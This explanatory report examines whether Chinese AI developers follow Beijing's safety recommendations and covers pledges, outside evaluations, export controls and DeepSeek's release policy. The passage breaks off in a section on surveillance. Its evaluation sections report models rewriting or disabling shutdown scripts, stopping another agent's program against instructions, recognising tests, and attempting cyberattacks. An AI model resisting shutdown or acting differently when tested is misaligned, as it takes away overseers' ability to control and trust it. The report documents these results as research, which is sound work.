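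## Do Chinese AI developers follow the safety practices Beijing recommends?

Chinese AI developers follow some of the safety practices Beijing recommends, but they seldom publish enough for outsiders to check. Under the main pledge that Chinese officials have encouraged, companies agree to form safety teams and test their models, but each company decides what result would be bad enough to stop a release. In 2026, several developers began to deal publicly with their models' dangerous abilities.

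### Two pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and the ministry's think tank CAICT announced it. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise to:

1. set up safety teams under a named leader, define "risk baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source projects;
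2. have specialists red-team each model before they release or update it;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. secure the hardware and software that run the models, and prepare for incidents;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
6. research the dangers of newer systems, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

The second promise comes closest to a test for catastrophic risk. But for large models it gives priority to reasoning and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and it doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. None of the six promises commits a company to letting outsiders test a model or to telling the authorities when one behaves dangerously.

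DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed. MiniMax signed under the name Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot was not among the first 17 signatories.

An earlier international pledge, the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is stricter on one point. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess severe risks and when they might not deploy a model, according to MLex (2025). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

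*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that the Chinese and Seoul pledges were similar and sometimes used identical language, though the Chinese pledge covers data, infrastructure and open source in more detail. The main difference is that the Seoul pledge is built around red lines, meaning dangers a company commits in advance not to accept. A company can therefore keep the Chinese pledge without saying what would make it hold back a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

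AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by autumn 2025, although compliance was patchy worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks that November, so publishing one was no longer unusual. AI Frontiers also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. Its absence may mean little if the second round was a plan for future work rather than a new promise.

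### The record of six companies

The table shows what is publicly known as of early December 2026. "None known" doesn't rule out private work.

| Company | Published safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests before release | Outside testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None as of June 2026 | None known | Commissioned one test; others tested its models without its help | None known |
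| Alibaba | None as of June 2026 | Discloses some results on misaligned behaviour; timing unclear | CAICT tested nine Qwen models | None known |
| Moonshot | None known | Measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights | British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 | None known |
| Z.ai | None as of June 2026, despite the Seoul pledge | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights over cyber risk | CAICT tested four GLM models; foreign institutes tested GLM-5.2 | Some internal systems for responding to incidents |
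| MiniMax | None as of October 2025, despite the Seoul pledge | None known | Included in Concordia AI's risk monitoring | None known |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The second column of results is the hardest to fill because developers rarely publish tests when they launch a model. According to China Economic Review, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine companies, including all six covered here. It found a safety result available at or before launch for only nine of the releases, and no safety disclosure at all for 813. The count starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere looked for catastrophic dangers, and it must include many minor versions. Even so, nine is very low for an industry that promised to test before release and to be open about risks.

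ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT released assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium and three low, and called the risk of the remaining one "controllable". The article also describes a separate test with Ant Group, in which CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. It thus treats both dangerous code and sensitive content in a model's reasoning as *anquan* problems.

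Incident reporting leaves the least public evidence. TC260's emergency guide recommends that companies report significant incidents to regulators, so any reports would probably stay inside the government. The public cannot tell whether a company has had no serious incident, hidden one or reported one properly.

### What Chinese testers measured

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks Chinese and foreign models over time for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous capabilities with how safely it behaves. A model can therefore get a worse score because it has become more capable, even if its safeguards are as good as before.

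*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that over a year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed consistently low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it rose early and then improved on cyberattacks, which suggests that some Chinese companies had started to strengthen their safeguards before the changes of 2026.

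In early 2026, protection against misuse kept improving, but safety against loss of control did not. New tests may explain part of the severalfold rise Concordia AI reported in August, because it launched version 2.0 of the platform only in July.

In November 2026 DeepSeek paid for an outside test of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI had access to the model only through the kind of interface that customers use.

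The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests. It was much safer than the previous version.

The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its answers. External guardrails, which are filters separate from the model, recovered between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

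Concordia AI also tested whether the model would let people shut it down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. This result bears directly on the claim that AI always remains under human control, but rewriting a script in a test doesn't show that people would be unable to switch off a real system.

A second Beijing group got a similar result from a smaller DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It did so in 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory,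 despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

The 2% figure suggests that the model was usually trying to finish its task rather than protect itself. If so, a company could fix much of the problem with clear instructions, though the problem could return if a user left them out.

Both groups warn that the models often seemed to know they were being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may disable a shutdown script because it thinks the situation is fictional. The test results could therefore understate or overstate the risk.

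Concordia AI has a stake in these results, since it sells advice and would like more developers to hire outside testers. DeepSeek chose a test whose title uses the European Union (EU) legal term "systemic risk". The five areas match the dangers in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European rules may have mattered more to DeepSeek than anything Beijing asked for.

### What the American government measured

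The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the planned release of its weights.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. The second used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

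| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would usually be harder to break into.

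The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This finding is better evidence of Moonshot's conduct than the scores are, but it can't be used to compare Moonshot with American companies, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

CAISI is not neutral, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls that China objects to. But the Kimi results are more credible because Britain was involved, the method is described in detail, and a government looking for an alarming story would be unlikely to choose the main finding.

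*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reaches harsher conclusions. It assesses seven Chinese developers, including every company in the company table except ByteDance. Remler argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can already do, not by how far they trail American ones. One of his main figures is that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This figure comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent mid-task. It describes models older than V4 Pro and concerns security against attackers more than willingness to do harm.

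Remler led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology, and he wrote his report to identify threats to American national security. He considers Chinese AI governance an instrument of political control rather than safety in the Western sense. He bases that conclusion as much on his account of the Party as on any test. An editor's note to a translation on the Chinese website Huxiu (2026) calls the report the product of a confrontational mindset, which hawks use to lobby for suppressing China. Supporters of each government therefore discount the other side's evaluations, sometimes with good reason.

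Congress has an interest in how Chinese models are judged. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, which finds that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The chairmen open the report with a comparison to Huawei, and their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. A finding that Chinese models are dangerous would help American competitors, so it needs support from measurements like those CAISI published for Kimi K3.

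### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices as well as how their models behave. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the results for the three Chinese companies.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | D- | D- | F |
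| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each scored a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025, while Alibaba's grade was unchanged. All three did best on current harms, which includes standard benchmarks of whether a model gives harmful answers and is the area closest to the content tests Chinese law already requires. They failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review.

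The index credits Z.ai with more openness than its Chinese peers and Alibaba with unusually clear disclosure of its models' misaligned behaviour. But it attributes all three companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. It also calls leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and the indicators it chose for its index reflect that. A company's score depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Companies that communicate mainly with their own regulators will therefore tend to score lower.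 However, Yi Zeng, who directs Beijing-AISI, was one of the seven reviewers, and the French company Mistral came last, which makes it harder to call the index simply anti-Chinese.

### What changed in 2026

Moonshot took the most concrete step. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity material from the data and the trial-and-error exercises used to train the model. This cut the model's score on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33%.

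Those numbers can support two different conclusions. One is that Moonshot takes safety seriously, because it accepted a weaker product in a field where customers pay for coding skill. The other is that the filtering did little to limit the model's hacking ability. The score would have risen by 57.5 points without filtering and still rose by 48 with it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain and released a model far better at hacking than its last one.

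Removing material from an open-weight model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because restoring missing knowledge takes suitable data and more work than training refusals away. TC260's second framework had suggested removing nuclear, biological and missile data, so in this case a developer used a method Beijing recommends, but for a danger the recommendation did not cover.

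Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave these figures in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out. Moonshot released the weights in early November, so outsiders can now test the released model, but they still can't test the unfiltered version that scored 90.5%.

Z.ai's delay in publishing the GLM-5.3 weights works differently, and its protection is temporary. While a model is available only as a service, the company can watch for misuse and block users, and defenders have more time to repair their software. The company loses that control once it publishes the weights.

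ByteDance's change is harder to assess. In August it created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. ByteDance can say it has the safety team and named leader that the 2024 pledge requires, but it is not publicly known whether anyone in the department looks for dangerous abilities.

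### Did the state cause these changes?

The government had several ways to influence the companies. Singer notes that earlier work by the AI Industry Alliance led to regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so signatories had reason to treat the 2024 pledge as a preview of future rules. CNAS (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. Z.ai's staged release came shortly afterwards, around the time the CAC flagged loss of control and biological risks.

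The timing is most suggestive for Moonshot. About a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that automatically find software flaws, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report (2026). Such rules might cover open weights, which anyone abroad can download.

But a week is too short to filter a model's training data and retrain it, so Moonshot must have started earlier, either on its own initiative or because officials had told it what was coming. The company's stated reason was that it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. A company that wants foreign customers would also have noticed other pressures building since the summer: two foreign governments had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attacks,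 and Washington had restricted even American models over their hacking capabilities.

No official has publicly claimed credit for any of these changes. The state could plausibly have influenced Z.ai and Moonshot, but there is little sign that it influenced DeepSeek's decision to hire Concordia AI. Even if officials did apply pressure, they may have wanted to keep valuable technology in China or to protect Chinese networks from attack. A developer would take much the same precautions for either reason.

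### What company practice can show about the state

DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models give officially approved answers to political questions, which shows that these companies comply when the government insists. The models' weak protection against hacking or biological misuse is therefore some evidence that officials have not insisted on stronger protection.

The lack of published test results on dangerous abilities is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't care about safety, because companies may show results to regulators without publishing them. A company's poor safety grade is also weak evidence about its government. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, but it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law in the world, and few people would conclude that the EU is insincere about safety.

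The wording of the 2024 pledge is better evidence of official priorities than the companies' record of keeping it, because bodies under the industry ministry led the effort. They borrowed much of the Seoul text's language but left out its red lines.

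## Does China's drive for speed and self-sufficiency contradict its calls for caution?

China's leaders have set numerical targets and deadlines for spreading AI through the economy, while their instructions on AI risk mostly have neither. Rapid adoption can be compatible with caution, since a country can put AI agents in every factory and still hold back a model that would help someone make a pathogen. As far as the public record shows, however, China's government has never offered to limit its own AI development, which is harder to reconcile with its calls for caution. In October 2026 it proposed limits on the AI technology that Chinese companies may send abroad, but these would barely restrict the open release of powerful models.

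### Targets and deadlines

In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016, while American start-ups received 38%.

The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is more about using AI than inventing it. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues to promote AI use. The table's entry for the plan uses the Central Committee's recommendations of October 2025, on which the government based it.

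| Document | On growth | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | A core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | First laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess AI's *anquan*, by 2025 |
| AI Plus (2025) | More than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 | Systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, with no date |
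| 15th Five-Year Plan (recommendations) | "Seize the commanding heights" of AI's use in industry | "Strengthen AI governance" by improving laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles |

The 2017 plan is unusual in setting a deadline for safety, so progress on safety can be compared with progress on growth. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts the "core industries of the intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan. If the plan's growth target uses the same measure, China reached it about four years early. China has only partly met the safety target. It has institutes that can test models and binding rules on AI services, but no national AI law.

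The missing numbers on risk are not damning by themselves, because nobody has a good measure of how safe a country's AI is, whereas officials can count devices. The Party's recommendations also list AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, as a field in which China needs stronger national security capabilities.

Incentives for local officials are a bigger problem. Asia Society reports that China assesses regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor can show results on at least three of these by helping a robotics company expand, but will have nothing to show for delaying an unsafe product, even if the delay prevents an accident.

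### Chips and computing power

The government also wants China to make its own AI chips. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, almost six times the size of the AI investment fund that followed in January 2025. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

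This policy slows Chinese AI in the short term. Practitioners told Asia Society's visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Developers still trained most frontier models on Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners outside China. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system. Developers also spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese hardware.

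A state data centre that gives up Nvidia chips gets less computing power for its money. Beijing has therefore accepted slower progress to gain one kind of *anquan*, freedom from suppliers that a foreign government can cut off. It is not publicly known to have made a comparable sacrifice to prevent catastrophic risk.

### Contradiction, balance or catching up?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project sees an outright contradiction. He argues that China usually puts economic or strategic goals ahead of safety when they conflict. As evidence, he points to provincial governments that ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. His recent example is Hello Auto, a self-driving car venture that a bike-sharing company started in June 2025. It planned to have 70,000 vehicles across China by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test cars had run over two pedestrians in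 Hunan, even though China already had standards for such vehicles.

The accident shows how a rush to deploy AI can hurt people. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because AI Plus rewards companies for using AI widely and sets no target for building the most capable system. China could meet the 70% goal using only models that pose no catastrophic risk.

Chinese officials deny any contradiction. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces their doctrine to Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". The 2023 rules on generative AI likewise commit the state to emphasizing both equally. Webster thinks the government knows that the two aims can conflict but insists on having both.

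The doctrine sets no priority between the two aims, and in practice either can prevail. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan call this effectively impossible. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and its economy was weak.

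Between 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government put control first. It stopped Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wiped out most of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. These actions help in judging China's sincerity about AI safety because they show that its leaders will accept large losses for aims they care about, though its leaders have not yet done so publicly to prevent a catastrophe from frontier AI.

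The most favourable explanation is that China is behind the United States in AI, so a Chinese slowdown would do little to delay the most dangerous systems if they appear first in America. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. They also report that America's four biggest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion combined.

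This explanation was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). With that gap, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model in January could be available for anyone to download by the summer.

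If being behind explains China's lack of restraint, caution should increase as the gap closes. Some evidence suggests it has. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. They have paid it more attention as the models have improved.

But a government that is behind can still make conditional promises. China could announce that it will stop the release of any model that reaches a certain level of ability in biology or hacking. The promise would hardly restrict Chinese developers while their models remained below that level, and outsiders could later check whether China kept it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published such thresholds, but the government has not adopted them.

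### The reply of September 2026

In September 2026 several American technology leaders called for AI development to slow down. On 15 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about these calls and how China judged the risks.

Guo said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China put equal emphasis on development and security and was improving its rules. He pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 had published the day before. He also said no country or company could develop effective solutions on its own.

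In Xinhua's account, Guo cited the speed of AI development as a reason for better rules but did not say whether China should try to slow it down. This fits the official doctrine that good governance makes it unnecessary to choose between safety and growth. It fits less well with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning about reckless competition, because speed is a large part of what makes competition reckless.

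Guo had other reasons to be vague. The calls came from people in the technology industry, not the American government. Xi was also due at the White House nine days later, and a spokesperson was unlikely to make a major concession at a daily briefing before then. But China's account of the White House talks contains no such offer either.

The closest China has come to limiting its own use of AI is the November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The statement restricts only that use and does not limit which models China can train. China's other proposals would bind all countries, but through rules that nobody has written yet. As far as is publicly known, the United States has not proposed a joint limit on AI development either, so China has not had to refuse one.

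Several Chinese developers told Asia Society's visitors that if the United States were serious about safety, it would let China have more chips, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. This argument is self-serving, since the same chips would train stronger models. But safety tests do use computing power, and a company short of it will probably use what it has on its next product.

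The visitors found more interest in checking models than in slowing their development. Several Chinese participants, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. China could show it was serious about this by letting outsiders test one of its models before release.

### Kimi K3 and the case for open weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi called for more open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Within a day of its launch, it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, overtaking Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

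Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. A few days earlier, British and American government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. In Chinese state media, by contrast, Chen and Gu present the release as an example of national strength at the start of the main part of their article on China's AI governance.

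TC260 warned in September, after the Kimi K3 release, that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but it had already raised the misuse of open models in 2025. Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. The inference depends on officials having examined the model closely, and there is little sign that they did.

Beijing has several reasons to accept the risk of open weights. Cheung and Wang describe them as a way around China's shortage of computing power, because developers worldwide improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model once its weights are public. Open weights also serve China's national security, because a government office, bank or military unit that holds them can run the model offline, on secret data, without depending on a foreign company.

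They also bring influence. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Just Security. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees a once-in-a-generation chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

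Companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing how much attention DeepSeek's open model won. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so the company had to be open to enter that market. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its best ones. Openness is therefore a business choice that the state encourages, and a company can abandon it without defying Beijing.

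A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a safety argument for openness. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument covers only the danger to China. It leaves out, for example, a criminal group that rents enough hardware to attack a hospital in another country, although Xi's speeches about the safety of humanity would seem to cover such an attack.

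### What the export controls would restrict

Officials began to reconsider in mid-2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that the Commerce Ministry led from June onwards about foreign access to China's best models. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

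Legal experts had been developing the idea of grading open models by risk. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed requiring only registration for basic models, but export controls and a security assessment for frontier models. Developers would in principle keep technology vital to national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

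On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list, and they decide for themselves whether their technology is on it.

The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict technology that uses it to find software flaws. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a further ban on exports of agents that serve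 national defence, key infrastructure or core government work.

How strictly the draft would treat a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, usually granted as soon as the company applies |
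| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and may need an ordinary licence |

For limiting catastrophic risk, this is close to backwards, because a company that installs its model for one known customer could face more scrutiny than one that gives the weights to everyone. The ministries would also exempt technology that is already public, so once a developer publishes a model, later exports of it would fall outside the controls. Concordia AI's newsletter summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight".

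### Safety, leakage or trade?

The Commerce Ministry's explanation sounds like Xi's speeches. Its spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could harm national security and the common security of humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The stated aim was to prevent abuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The spokesperson also spoke of guarding against loss of control over technology and its improper spread.

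But the spokesperson also cited national security to justify controls on solar technology, including large production lines for polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. Because the ministry gives the same reason for solar technology as for malicious code, that reason is weak evidence of its motives, and the provisions themselves are more informative.

The items on malicious code and software flaws best fit a concern about safety, although the first targets the spokesperson named were sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure, defence and government. The ministries also proposed a ban on exports of certain technology for handling pathogens. However, they did not mention biological or chemical weapons when they publicly explained the AI items, so only half of Huang's proposal has a counterpart in that explanation.

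Most of the other AI provisions are easier to explain as protection against leaks. They cover models trained on sensitive data and the design of advanced AI chips. Companies must also register when a foreign owner takes control of listed Chinese technology. Such a change of ownership could take the technology out of China's reach, but it would not make it more dangerous. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times said the update would help prevent the outflow of core technologies.

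Commercial and diplomatic interests explain most of the exemptions. Foreign customers have become the main source of growth for Chinese AI companies, according to Asia Society, and the draft does not restrict sales of online access. The ministry promised extra help for exports between WAICO members, which gives other countries a reason to join.

Leakage is therefore the best single explanation of the controls, with safety as a real but smaller motive. In July, when the controls were only a rumour, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it unclear whether the motive was worry about AI itself or about losing know-how. The ministries could still turn the draft into a safety measure by testing what a model can do before they grant the automatic licence. They already know which companies plan to publish through their registration system.

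The draft also complicates Xi's complaint about other countries. In July he urged governments not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI, but three months later his own ministries cited national security in proposing limits on AI exports. The Commerce Ministry says its controls are narrow, follow international practice and target no particular country. American officials describe their chip controls similarly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposals as part of China's competition with Washington.

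### DeepSeek's conditions for open release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek went further than the government by publishing a policy that requires a separate approval before it releases the weights of a model cleared for use on its website. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest model already available for anyone to download and with the best closed models.

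TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains the three resulting levels. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the strongest open one. If the model equals or beats that one, the company must do more analysis, reduce the risks and give further approval. If the model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it can document that the model stays safely below the company's red lines. DeepSeek judges cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control separately, and it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service.

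A developer behind the frontier gives up little by making a conditional promise like this one, though the promise does address the weakness TC260 described in open models. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, according to Asia Society, but whether officials asked for the policy is not publicly known, and no outside body enforces it.

The policy's lowest level also has a flaw, because its standard depends on what competitors do. If a rival published a model much better at hacking than anything available before, DeepSeek could release one almost as good without the extra checks, on the grounds that the danger was already public. If every Chinese developer used the same rule, the least cautious would set the standard for the rest. A government could prevent that by setting one fixed limit for all companies.

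## Does "people-centred AI" fit with AI surveillance in China?

Chinese officials generally use "people-centred AI" to mean that AI should serve the welfare and security of the population as a whole, and AI surveillance fits that meaning. It does not fit a standard under which each person has rights that the state must respect. In Xinjiang, the western region where police have used surveillance most harshly, surveillance is hard to defend even under the official meaning.

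### What "people-centred" means

In his Shanghai keynote, Xi asked all countries to take a "people-centered approach" to AI and to make it a driver of "shared prosperity and common security". He did not mention privacy or individual rights.

Officials use the phrase in much the same way at home. Chinese guidelines on large AI models in government, translated by CSET, include "a people-centered approach" among their principles. The stated aims are to help government staff and give the public convenient services. In Xinhua's account of the November 2025 Politburo session, Xi listed "putting the people first" directly after the Party's leadership.

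An official can therefore call a camera network people-centred if it shortens traffic jams, catches thieves and prevents riots, even if the people it films have not agreed to it.

A rights-based standard considers how surveillance affects each person being watched, so a benefit to the majority is not enough to justify it. In its assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) sets out the usual test. Any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary to protect an essential interest of society, and proportionate, with safeguards against abuse.

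China has accepted parts of this standard. It is a party to the UN convention against racial discrimination, and it has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. Its officials therefore cannot easily dismiss individual rights as a purely Western idea.

### From a camera to a knock on the door

China's police began to link their databases around 2000. In 2003 they started to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. A modern system works in four stages:

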